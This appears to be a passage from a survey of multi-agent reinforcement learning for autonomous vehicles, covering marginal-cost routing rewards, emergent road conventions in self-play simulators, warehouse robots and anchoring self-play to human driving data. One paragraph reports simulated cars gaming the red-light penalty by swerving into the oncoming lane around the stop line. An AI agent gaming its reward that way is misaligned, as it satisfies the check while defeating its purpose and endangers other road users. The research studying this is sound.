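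Psarou and colleagues argue that such learning could disrupt real traffic, because no simulator models human route choice well enough for the cars to finish training in one. A company could avoid much of the disruption by training its cars in simulation and keeping their policies fixed afterwards. But the result with adapting drivers suggests this approach is limited, since people may change their own routes in response.

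### The marginal cost matrix

The toll in the two-road example makes drivers take account of the delay they cause others. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, published that October, build this delay into each car's reward instead. (A later section covers other rewards that count other agents' interests.)

To measure the delay that one car causes, the researchers simulate the day again without that car and keep everyone else's route the same. The change in each of the other cars' journey times goes into one column of a table called the marginal cost matrix. The sum of the column is the total delay the car caused. In simplified form, the car's reward is then:

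reward = −(own journey time) − β·(total delay to others)

The weight β sets how much the delay to others counts. The October study also compresses large delays so a few extreme values don't dominate the sum.

In one sample from the matrix, two cars on the longer route delay a car on the shorter route, one by 21 seconds and the other by 9.6 seconds. The car that caused the 9.6-second delay set off later but had priority at the junction.

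The study used a road layout called Two-Route (Yield), which was almost the same as the one in the February experiment, again with ten learning cars and 12 human drivers. Without the added term, journeys averaged 62.0 to 65.7 seconds for the cars and 64.4 to 70.3 seconds for the human drivers, depending on the algorithm. With it, they averaged 57.7 to 59.2 seconds for the cars and 51.1 to 51.7 seconds for the human drivers. Some algorithms got close to the best outcome after about 100 simulated days.

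In this set-up the human drivers always take the shorter route. The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten cars and found only one equilibrium, in which the cars take the shorter route too. This is the best outcome for everyone. Adding the new term did not change the equilibrium, so the term helped the cars reach one that already existed.

The researchers' proof that the equilibrium stays the same assumes that when a car saves time by switching routes, the other cars as a group save time too. That is false in the two-road example, where a driver who moves to the narrow road saves time but delays others. In such a network, the term can help only if it changes the equilibrium, as the toll does.

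Psarou and colleagues then used a map of Saint-Arnoult, a small French town, with 111 drivers, ten of them learning cars. Adding the term cut the total travel time from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, about 0.02 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the total with selfish cars varied by about 16 seconds between runs. Six of the ten learning cars had shorter journeys and four had longer ones, for a net saving of 7.2 seconds across the ten. One car alone saved 7.1 seconds.

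### Longer journeys for human drivers

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) found clearer effects in larger networks. It simulated the German city of Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles and the French town of Provins with 523. In the main Ingolstadt experiment, 40 per cent of the vehicles were cars that learned independently for 10,000 days. The table gives the change in average journey time compared with the period before these cars were introduced.

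| | Human drivers | Learning cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| Delay to others added, β = 0.1 | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

With the selfish reward, traffic as a whole moved slightly faster, but the human drivers were worse off, which the city-wide average does not show. The added term removed about a third of this harm. Its reported benefit to the learning cars was only 0.05 percentage points, while results varied between runs by about 0.7.

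Raising the weight to β = 0.2 left the city as a whole slightly worse off than with selfish cars. Compared with β = 0.1, the human drivers gained another 0.1 percentage points, but the cars lost 1.3 points and the city lost 0.5.

In Provins, β = 1 also increased the city's total travel time. This is surprising, because at β = 1 a car's reward equals the negative of everyone's total travel time, apart from an amount its own choice of route can't affect. The cars therefore have no conflict with each other, and the best outcome for the city is an equilibrium. The cars probably failed to find this outcome, perhaps partly because the added term combines small changes in hundreds of other journeys, which makes it a noisy signal to learn from.

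Re-running the simulation for every car takes a lot of computation. The main Ingolstadt experiment needed about 4.1 million extra runs. The researchers therefore also tried adding the term only for the learning cars whose route choices seemed to affect traffic most. When a tenth of the cars had it, those cars' journeys became 0.18 per cent longer than before, while the selfish cars' journeys became 4.21 per cent shorter. An owner who could choose would therefore have a reason to leave the term out and benefit from its use in other people's cars.

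### From small networks to cities

The two-route experiments show that cars learning at the same time can fail even when the best choice is obvious, but they don't measure how much harm to expect in a city, partly because the researchers designed the junction to have this problem. Most algorithms in the February 2025 experiment made the average journey at least a quarter longer, while selfish learning in Ingolstadt made it slightly shorter.

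Results also vary within one network. In *URB*, a benchmark for learned routing, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) trained cars for 6,000 days in Saint-Arnoult, Provins and Ingolstadt, again with a 40 per cent share. None of the four algorithms matched the earlier human average in the two larger networks. In Ingolstadt, cars trained with independent PPO averaged 4.72 minutes, compared with 4.21 for all drivers before the cars were introduced. The 2026 study used a different algorithm and longer training, and found that learning cars in Ingolstadt outperformed the drivers they replaced. The earlier result therefore does not rule out cars learning good routes there.

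The benchmark also included a simple alternative to learning, in which each car takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads. In all three places, this gave the cars shorter journeys than any of the learning algorithms did.

Even the larger simulations leave out much of real traffic. In them, the same people make the same trips at the same times every day, and each driver picks from a few routes before setting off and never changes route on the way. In the 2026 study, the human drivers also stop adapting once the learning cars arrive. The experiments all come from overlapping teams in Kraków that use the same simulation tools, so an independent replication would be valuable. Akman and colleagues also note that their benchmark has only one fleet of driverless cars, whereas a real city may have several competing ones.

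## How road conventions emerge in self-play training

Besides choosing routes, drivers have to settle matters such as which side to pass on and who goes first. They can often do so with a convention, which is a shared pattern of behaviour that each agent does best to follow if the others follow it, even though another pattern would also have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) observe that neither side is better, but that agreeing on one makes roads safer and faster because drivers no longer have to dodge oncoming cars.

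A law is a rule that a state makes and enforces. It may back up a convention, such as driving on the right, but drivers would keep right without the law once everyone else did. People follow a norm backed by sanctions partly because others punish those who break it, for instance by hooting at a queue-jumper. Braking in time to avoid the car ahead is optimal behaviour rather than a convention, because drivers have no equally good alternative to agree on.

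In training, a penalty written into the reward works like a sanction. If a simulated car stops at a red light because its designer penalized crossing the line, it is following an enforced rule, and no convention has emerged.

Stopping at red is partly a convention. The choice of colour is arbitrary, but whether a driver gains by stopping depends on the traffic. Suppose the payoffs are those of the give-way game, where crossing first is worth 3, waiting and crossing second is worth 1, and a crash is worth −10. If a car is coming on the other road with probability q, running the light is worth 3(1 − q) − 10q, or 3 − 13q. This is less than 1 when q is above 2/13, or about 15 per cent. When the other road is busier than that, drivers do best to stop even if nobody enforces the rule. A driver who can see that the other road is empty gains by running the light, and only a sanction would prevent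 it.

First come, first served is also a mixed case. If one car arrives well before the other, it makes sense for it to go first, since the junction would otherwise stand empty. If they arrive almost together, they need a rule, but giving priority to the car on the right would work just as well. The advantage of serving the first arrival first is that it keeps the longest wait short. Pal and colleagues instead justify the rule by saying that it minimises the average wait, but if all cars take equally long to cross, any order that keeps the junction busy gives the same average.

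### Crowded roads and poor sensors

Pal and colleagues tested whether road rules would appear without anyone programming them. Each car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting another car or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky driving and for being far from the destination. The reward did not refer to lanes, signals or priority. The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures distances along a set of rays, and the researchers made it less reliable by randomly deleting some of the rays.

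They reported seven behaviours:

- Cars stopped at traffic signals.
- They kept to lanes.
- They let the car that reached a junction first leave first, about 85 per cent of the time.
- They used a one-bit message, which only the car behind could receive, to indicate their heading.
- On a one-way road, faster and slower cars sorted themselves into different lanes.
- They kept a safe distance from the car ahead 98.45 per cent of the time, compared with 99.56 per cent for human drivers in a set of recorded journeys.
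- They slowed down near pedestrians on a crosswalk.

The penalty for collisions makes keeping a safe distance and slowing for pedestrians close to optimal, so the other behaviours are better candidates for conventions.

A car trained alone had no reason to follow the signals. Cars trained in denser traffic ran them less often, and so did cars with noisier sensors. Both results fit the calculation above. Denser traffic raises q, the chance that another car is coming. A car with a noisy sensor can't reliably check whether the junction is clear, so it has to go by the average risk.

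Lanes followed a similar pattern. Cars kept to them more consistently when 25 or 50 per cent of the lidar rays were missing than when the sensor was perfect, but they learned poorly when 75 per cent were missing. Cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout when there were few of them, and kept to one side of the road when there were more. In the version with eight cars, they kept to the right.

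The cars sometimes settled on rules that differed from human ones. They received the state of a traffic signal as one of three numbers, with no colours attached. After training, the researchers inferred from each policy's behaviour which number it treated as red. Two separately trained policies could therefore respond to the same signal in opposite ways. On the one-way road, the faster cars settled on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of the usual arrangement in countries that drive on the right.

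The experiment also gave the cars few choices. In the signal tests, they moved along fixed straight paths and controlled only their acceleration. In the lane tests, each car committed to a path at the start and could not change lanes.

### Rules that designers put in the reward

Five years later, a team at Apple applied self-play to driving on a much larger scale. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which agents drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users. One neural network controls all of them, including the cyclists and pedestrians.

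Each agent maximises its own reward, and the simulator draws most of the weights in that reward at random at the start of each episode. The weight on collisions ranges from 0 to 3, so a slow crash barely lowers some agents' reward but greatly lowers others'. An agent observes its own weights but not other agents' weights or destinations, so it has to learn to cope with drivers who run red lights or, in rare cases, drive against the traffic.

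As training went on, the agents learned zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns to enter one. They also cleared occasional gridlocks and got through busy roundabouts and junctions without signals. In one test, an accident left a motorway with a single open lane. After a billion steps of training, only cars towards the right of the road got past, but after 100 billion, all of them did reliably.

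The finished policy did well on three driving benchmarks without training on the human driving recorded in them. On nuPlan, which is based on real journeys in four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On Waymax, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenarios, compared with 4.59 per cent for a policy trained to imitate human drivers. In a long simulation with every agent set to drive cautiously, the cars averaged 3 million km between incidents.

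These results show that self-play can produce careful drivers, but Gigaflow's reward already contained several road rules. Keeping right did not emerge from self-play, because agents earned more for driving in a lane's designated direction. The training maps were also sometimes mirrored, so the correct side varied and each agent had to read it from the map.

Crossing a red line carried a penalty, so stopping at red did not emerge on its own there either. When the researchers lowered the penalty's weight, the policy ran red lights more readily. They kept red lights to at most ten seconds in training, so that agents with a high penalty would never gain by running one to save time. The gridlock results also came partly from a small reward for moving forward, which made the agents better at avoiding gridlock.

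No part of the reward determined who went first at a merge, which makes the zipper merge a better example of an emergent convention.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They also examined which traffic rules their cars had learned. The table shows which rules the three studies covered directly in their rewards.

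| | Pal and colleagues | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Sisask and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drive in the lane's direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop at red | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop at a stop sign | No | Unclear | No |
| Who goes first at a merge or a junction without signals | No | No | No |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting to cross | No | No | No |

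Gigaflow's main text says that agents lose reward for running stop signs, but its appendix defines the penalty only for red lights, so it is unclear whether the penalty also covers stop signs.

### Who gives way in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios in which two cars head for the same junction or roundabout and would collide if both kept a constant speed. In each, one car is on the main road and the other comes from a side road with a stop line. On the Tartu map, these lines represent both stop and give-way signs, so the side-road car should let the other go first. The same trained policy drove both cars.

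There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases and the side-road car in only 41 per cent. With so few scenarios, chance could easily have produced that split. When the researchers repeated the test with the stop lines hidden, the outcome changed in one scenario. The side-road car gave way in that scenario, although it had not done so when the line was visible.

The cars had evidently learned to settle who goes first without using the line. They may have relied on speed, distance or the shape of the junction, but the test did not separate these cues. The cars did not collide in any of the 63 scenarios, which is encouraging, but that is too few to rule out a collision rate of up to about 5 per cent.

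The cars did better at turning from the correct lane. In 128 scenarios where they started in the wrong lane and had to change before turning, they failed only once. They changed lanes late for left turns, just one to three seconds ahead.

The cars treated pedestrians inconsistently. When someone stood waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind them in 71 per cent and passed in front of them in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85 per cent. But a car that passes behind a walking pedestrian may only be avoiding a collision, which a driver with no notion of priority would also do.

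Some cars also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. In the simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and these cars swerved into the oncoming lane to drive round the end of it. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Most of the rest happened because CARLA also penalises cars that have crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

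### One careless driver

Like Gigaflow, the Tartu simulator gives each car its own random weight on collisions, here between 0 and 1. If we call cars with a weight below 0.1 careless, two careless cars make up about 1 per cent of pairs on the road but 8 per cent of collisions. At least one car was careless in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent of random pairs. These figures imply that a pair with a careless car is roughly four times as likely to collide as a pair without one.

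The other car's weight made little difference, so driving carefully gave limited protection against a careless partner. Carelessness therefore imposes an externality on other drivers. The size of the effect is uncertain because only cars with a weight below 0.5 could keep driving after a crash and crash again.

### Whether designers still need to code the rules

Pal and colleagues suggested that engineers might not have to hard-code road rules, because these could emerge in training as the best way to keep traffic moving. Results from Tartu, where Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations on CARLA, lend this idea some support. In 62 per cent of the violations, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a danger. The cars had therefore learned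 much of what a stop sign is for, but not to stop where and when the law requires.

The main difficulty with the idea is that a convention is a choice between patterns that work equally well, so a reward for arriving quickly and safely doesn't show an agent which one people have chosen. Training can lead cars to agree on a side of the road, but they have an even chance of agreeing on the wrong one unless the map or the reward indicates the right one. The same applies to priority at a junction, where letting the side-road car go first also prevents a crash.

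More training may still help with rules that have a safety purpose. Gigaflow's network is about ten times the size of the Tartu ones and was trained on far more driving. On three sets of CARLA routes, its stop-sign violation scores were between 0 and 0.03, compared with 0.64 to 2.13 for the better Tartu model. This would be good evidence that the rule emerges with scale, unless the designers coded the rule by including a penalty for running stop signs in Gigaflow's reward. The contradictory descriptions of the reward make it hard to tell whether they did.

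Sisask and colleagues propose larger-scale training and explicit guidance, such as a penalty for driving past pedestrians waiting to cross. But some rules are hard to write as rewards. For example, the researchers have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line. For such cases, they suggest combining self-play with human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues do.

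*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, builds more human road behaviour into the reward. It trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own type of reward, and describes the setting as mixed-motive. Pedestrians lose reward while they are on the road outside a crosswalk, and cyclists gain a bonus for riding near the edge of the road, so crosswalk use and kerbside cycling are not emergent here.

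Chang and colleagues report one pattern that they did not reward. As they raised the number of pedestrians from 64 to 1,024, more of them walked in groups and in the same direction. Their baseline, a crowd of motionless pedestrians facing random directions, showed almost no such grouping. But the simulator places pedestrians' goals along pavements and crosswalks, so many would walk in the same direction even if they ignored each other. A more informative baseline would be pedestrians who walk to the same goals without reacting to anyone.

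Training with a realistic mix of road users helped the cars. On InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult encounters, the full system scored 67.5, while a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward leaves them out.

### Shared weights and separate owners

In all these driving studies, the cars share a neural network or large parts of one, but not necessarily a goal. In a simple policy-gradient method, the two possible ways of training a shared network are:

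own rewards: change in weights ∝ Σ_i A_i · ∇log π(a_i)

group total: change in weights ∝ Σ_i (Σ_j A_j) · ∇log π(a_i)

Here A_i measures how much better agent i's own rewards turned out than expected, and ∇log π(a_i) is the change in the network that makes agent i's action more likely. The first rule makes an action more likely if it went well for the agent that took it, while the second does so if things went well for the whole group.

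The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. If one network controls both players and cooperates with probability p, each player's average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which increases with p and reaches 3 at p = 1. Training on the group total therefore leads to cooperation. But if each copy learns from its own reward and treats the other as fixed, defecting gives a higher payoff at every value of p, as it did for separate learners, so the network learns to defect against itself.

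The Gigaflow and Tartu cars each learn from their own rewards, so the results are directly relevant to mixed-motive games. Pal and colleagues, however, state their objective as the sum of all the cars' returns, so their cars' courteous driving is weaker evidence of how self-interested drivers would behave.

Sharing a network matters more when the cars must agree on a convention. If the network starts to favour the right side of the road, every car does so at once, and each then does better by keeping right. If two companies train their fleets separately, and each fleet is equally likely to settle on either side, the fleets end up on different sides half the time.

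In the give-way game, identical cars that receive exactly the same observations will go with the same probability. The only stable choice is 3/14, which gives each car an average payoff of about 0.21, compared with 2 if they took turns. To do better, they need a difference that both can see, such as which car is closer to the junction. A shared network makes it easy for them to interpret that difference in the same way. This may be why the Tartu cars never collided in the 63 conflicts despite ignoring the stop lines.

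The same cars had more trouble with vehicles that did not share their network. On CARLA, they sometimes pulled out to overtake in front of an oncoming car controlled by the simulator. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. Such standoffs, together with stops in tight turns, left cars blocked in 17 per cent of scenarios. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

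Gigaflow's policy coped better with unfamiliar drivers in benchmarks, probably in part because random, hidden reward weights made its training partners less predictable. But simple programs controlled most of the other traffic in those benchmarks. Two companies' learned policies could fare differently when they meet, because each might have settled on its own convention.

### Robots in narrow corridors

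Warehouse robots face a version of the give-way game in aisles too narrow for two to pass. *PRIMAL* (2018), an early system that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a central planner, ran on physical robots in a mock factory but left corridors and aisles to future work. *PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020) extended it to simulated grids full of long corridors. Each robot sees only the squares around it. It loses 0.3 reward for every step it spends away from its goal and 2 for a collision, and gets 5 on arrival.

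Without special training in coordination, the robots took the shortest path to their goals and ignored each other, even though coordinating could have shortened their own journeys. The researchers therefore imposed two conventions. A robot must not enter a corridor while another is coming the opposite way, and a robot inside must not turn back unless there is a deadlock. The ban on turning back also lets waiting robots know which end the other will leave by.

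Together, the two rules mean first come, first served. This is a convention, because making the first robot back out could also prevent deadlock, but the researchers chose the convention themselves. During training, the software blocked moves that broke the rules, and a separate error term taught the network to avoid them. The robots eventually chose permitted moves more than 99.5 per cent of the time. In about half of the training episodes, the robots also imitated a central planner, so they did not learn the rest of their coordination purely by trial and error.

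The conventions made almost no difference in teams of up to 64 robots. In teams of 128 or more, they increased deliveries per step by about 10 per cent. Damani and colleagues suggest that in small teams, the benefit of order only offsets the robots' loss of freedom of movement.

They also argue that rewards can't teach such conventions effectively. That may be too strong, because the robots had little practice compared with the agents in the driving work. The robots trained for at most about 70 million robot steps, and Gigaflow's cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing at 100 million steps. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the robots might have discovered a corridor rule with much more training.

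Robots did learn to handle blockages in later work. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, compared learned policies with conventional rule-based methods in simulated warehouses and production areas. The learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts, especially when an evaluator with more information guided their training. In simple or spacious layouts, fixed rules remained competitive and needed less computing power.

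Other designers avoid the need for a convention by assigning priority centrally. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), a learned policy ranks the robots, and a planner finds their paths in that order. The system sends some robots away from congested areas to clear a path for others. A warehouse operator can do this because it controls every robot, whereas cars from competing companies have no common planner to rank them.

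## Why learned conventions may not fit other drivers

Cars from competing companies have to share conventions with each other and with human drivers, and self-play alone doesn't ensure that they will. Two fleets that train separately can learn to drive on different sides of the road. Neither company would find the problem in its own tests, because each fleet drives well in its own simulator.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) defines this problem precisely. Two equilibria, π and π′, each assign a policy to every agent. They are incompatible if the mixture (π_i, π′_−i), in which agent i follows π and everyone else follows π′, is not an equilibrium.

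In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, an equilibrium policy secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent, even an unfamiliar one. An equilibrium policy for driving has no such guarantee, so the conventions it learned may not work with other drivers.

When more conventions would work equally well, two training runs are less likely to settle on the same one. In another of the paper's games, a speaker uses 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. If all were equally likely, two separately trained pairs would have a 1 in 6,840 chance of learning the same language.

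### Moving a driver between populations

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, ten agents move around a grid. Each knows where its destination is but sees only the agents near it. It earns 1 for every destination it reaches, and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Training lasted 800,000 episodes, and the researchers raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half because the agents could otherwise get stuck never moving.

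Researchers ran the training 20 times. Some populations learned to keep left and others to keep right, and both kinds earned high rewards. The researchers then placed one agent from one run among nine from another. Its reward was much lower if the nine drove on the other side. Testing separately trained agents together is called cross-play.

A similar gap appears in more realistic traffic. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a self-play policy in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. It scored 59.5 out of 100 when the other cars also ran a self-play policy, 45.1 when they followed simple rules for staying in their lane and keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, and 37.1 when they repeated recorded human trajectories.

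Over 100 billion training steps, the policy's collision rate stayed near zero with self-play traffic, but with the rule-based drivers it was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve.

Clashing conventions are only one possible reason. A car that has trained only with skilled copies of itself may never have learned to cope with a slow or unresponsive driver. Recorded traffic may also be harder in general, since three of the four other driving systems in the test, all except a model trained to imitate people, scored lower with it than with self-play traffic.

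### A few observations of the local convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy is to show the agent a little of how its future partners behave, while it still learns mostly by self-play. Each agent maximises:

expected reward + λ · Σ log π_i(a | s)

The sum is over the observed pairs of a state s and the action a taken in it. Each term is zero if the policy is certain to take the observed action, and very negative if it almost never does. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

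Twenty observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for a newcomer training through self-play to settle on the right side of the road. It then earned almost as much as an agent that had trained with the population from the start. An agent that learned only by copying the same 20 observations drove badly.

The observations were enough because the agent only had to tell two conventions apart. If each observed move is twice as likely under the correct convention as under the other, and the moves are independent, 20 moves favour the correct one by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Copying alone needs far more data, because the agent has to learn from examples what to do in every situation it might meet. With self-play, it can learn most of that from the reward.

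Lerer and Peysakhovich also study a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns switching to their best response. Before the players start learning, they overwrite the players' starting policies with the observed actions. They prove a result for games in which a player who moves closer to a convention gives the other more reason to follow it. In these games, players who would have reached the observed convention anyway still reach it after the overwriting. With the right observation, overwriting can also lead players to the convention from some starting policies that would have led elsewhere.

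If training uses the observations throughout, agents can settle on an arrangement that would not be stable without them. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns one point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one agent has to choose A, the other four can settle on B, but the fifth would switch to B if it were free to. Gradually reducing λ, the weight on the observations, to zero avoids this, although keeping it constant caused no visible trouble in the experiments.

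The method can even find a convention that self-play misses. In a stag hunt on a grid, independent learners did not learn to hunt together in any run, but they often did when given a moderate number of observations of hunters.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method assumes that the existing population plays an equilibrium, and they tested it with trained agents as partners rather than people. They also leave for future work the cases where agents' interests partly conflict. In the give-way game, a newcomer could learn from observations who usually goes first but might still prefer a different arrangement.

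### Thirty minutes of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues applied a similar idea to realistic traffic. They worried that cars rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive sideways, in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

They first train a network, the anchor, to copy human driving. Waymo's recordings consist of nine-second scenes, and the researchers use only the path of Waymo's own car, which an expert was driving by hand. They work out which action would produce each tenth of a second of that path, then fit the anchor τ by minimising:

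−Σ log τ(a | o)

Here o is what the car observes and a is what the driver did. Two hundred scenes make 30 minutes of driving. The researchers then freeze the anchor and train a new policy π from scratch by self-play, minimising:

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E_o[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ]

θ stands for the weights of the policy's network. L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, and the second term is a penalty for diverging from the anchor. E_o averages over the situations that the self-play cars get into, including ones that never occur in the recordings, and λ stays at 0.075 throughout. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two policies are:

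D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ_a τ(a | o) · log( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) )

Suppose the anchor waits at a junction with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes. A policy that waits half the time has a divergence of 0.19, which adds about 0.014 to the loss. A policy that waits only 1 per cent of the time has a divergence of 3.19, which adds 0.24. The policy can still depart from human habits, but training favours dropping a common one only if that reduces the rest of the loss by more than the added penalty.

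The researchers tested the cars with human replay, in which the policy drives one car and all the others repeat their recorded trajectories. A collision counts as the tested car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the tested car was moving towards that vehicle. The results come from 10,000 scenes not used in training. The last row is SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic.

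| Training | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
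| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring a self-play policy to a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut its at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving. The anchor model arrived safely in only 37 per cent of scenes, so the policy must have learned most of its skill from self-play.

But the cars left the road about twice as often as before, and collisions that were not their fault rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. The share of clean arrivals therefore hardly changed, and with only ten minutes of data it fell.

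Some of the extra departures from the road may occur because the agents faithfully copy human drivers. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' paths using the simulator's limited set of actions, those paths left the mapped road in 1.2 per cent of scenes.

The remaining at-fault collisions were milder. The share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The anchored cars also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for cars trained by self-play alone. Discounting future rewards gives cars without an anchor a reason to rush.

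Slower driving could explain much of the improvement, and it is not a convention in the sense used here. In videos, the anchored cars also kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions, which looks more like shared custom. Comparing them with self-play cars that are penalized for speeding but have no human data would help separate the two explanations.

The 30 minutes also exclude some of the human input. Training used road layouts, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes, which together last 125 hours. When training used only ten such scenes, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent, even with the 30-minute anchor.

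Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 scenes in which the most paths crossed. Policies anchored with at least 30 minutes of human data had an at-fault rate of 2.1 to 2.8 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for self-play alone and 2.7 per cent for SMART. These figures show almost no advantage over SMART, although the researchers write that the anchored policies still outperform both alternatives.

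### Large reference models and hand-tuned rewards

Some months earlier, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, had anchored self-play to a much stronger model of human driving. Their system, SPACeR, uses an imitation model that sees the whole scene, while each self-play car sees only its own surroundings. A car earns extra reward for actions that the model considers likely, and there is also a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction:

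D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

At the junction where people wait 80 per cent of the time, a car that always waited would have a divergence of 0.22 under SPACeR's version. Under Cornelisse and colleagues' version, the divergence would be infinite, because the car would never do what people do the other 20 per cent of the time. SPACeR therefore mainly discourages actions that people rarely take, while the other method also discourages cars from giving up actions that people take fairly often.

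On Waymo's measure of realism, which compares simulated driving with recordings, SPACeR scored 0.741, between self-play alone at 0.710 and the best imitation model at 0.766. SPACeR's cars collided and left the road less often than the imitation models' cars. SPACeR also ran about ten times as fast as those models, which matters because Chang, Rangesh and colleagues want to use its cars as traffic for testing other driving systems.

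A better reference model made surprisingly little difference. One that scored only 0.636 for realism still produced a policy that scored 0.732. Cornelisse and colleagues found that 30 minutes of data raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725 and that more data did not raise it further. This fits Lerer and Peysakhovich's explanation, in which human data guide self-play towards the right behaviour and the agents learn the rest from the reward.

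Gigaflow's designers relied on a reward instead of human demonstrations. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in that reward, and such tuning may be hard to repeat. Sisask and colleagues used similar terms, and their agents had a collision rate of 2.20 per cent on the Waymax benchmark, about five times Gigaflow's. Their network was also much smaller, so the reward may not be the cause.

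Distelzweig and colleagues agree that Gigaflow's random reward weights helped prepare its cars for unfamiliar drivers, but point out that someone still has to choose the range of weights. A car also can't learn which side of the road a particular country uses just by training with varied partners.

*TerraZero* (2026), which describes another self-play driving system, objects that an imitation penalty ties cars to recorded human demonstrations when self-play could explore beyond them. The penalty evidently ties them only loosely, since Cornelisse and colleagues' policies far surpassed their anchors. It could still rule out a better way of driving that no human uses, but driving that way might confuse the people nearby.

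### Recorded drivers do not react

Human replay has a serious weakness as a test of coordination because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. Suppose a driver in the recording sped up because Waymo's car was holding back. If the tested car pulls out instead, the recorded car drives into it, although a real driver might have braked. A tested car can therefore do well by matching the original car's timing, even if it can't work out with another driver who should go first.

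The increase in collisions that were not the tested car's fault may be an example. Slower cars are more likely to be hit from behind by recorded traffic that can't brake for them.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some policies directly against the recordings. In human replay, these policies had at-fault rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, lower than any anchored policy's. When the same policies drove all the cars, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. Evidently, a policy can fit the recordings very well and still coordinate less well with cars that react.

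The researchers also tested their anchored cars with reactive rule-based traffic in the 200 difficult scenes. The at-fault rates were:

| Human driving copied | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The benefit of human data was smaller and less consistent when the other cars could react. Clean arrivals in reactive traffic were 89.3 per cent without human data and 89.0 per cent with either 30 minutes or 3 hours of it. This suggests that human replay overstates how much the anchor helps. It does not show that the anchor is useless with real drivers, because the rule-based drivers only follow their lane and keep their distance, which makes them a poor substitute for people.

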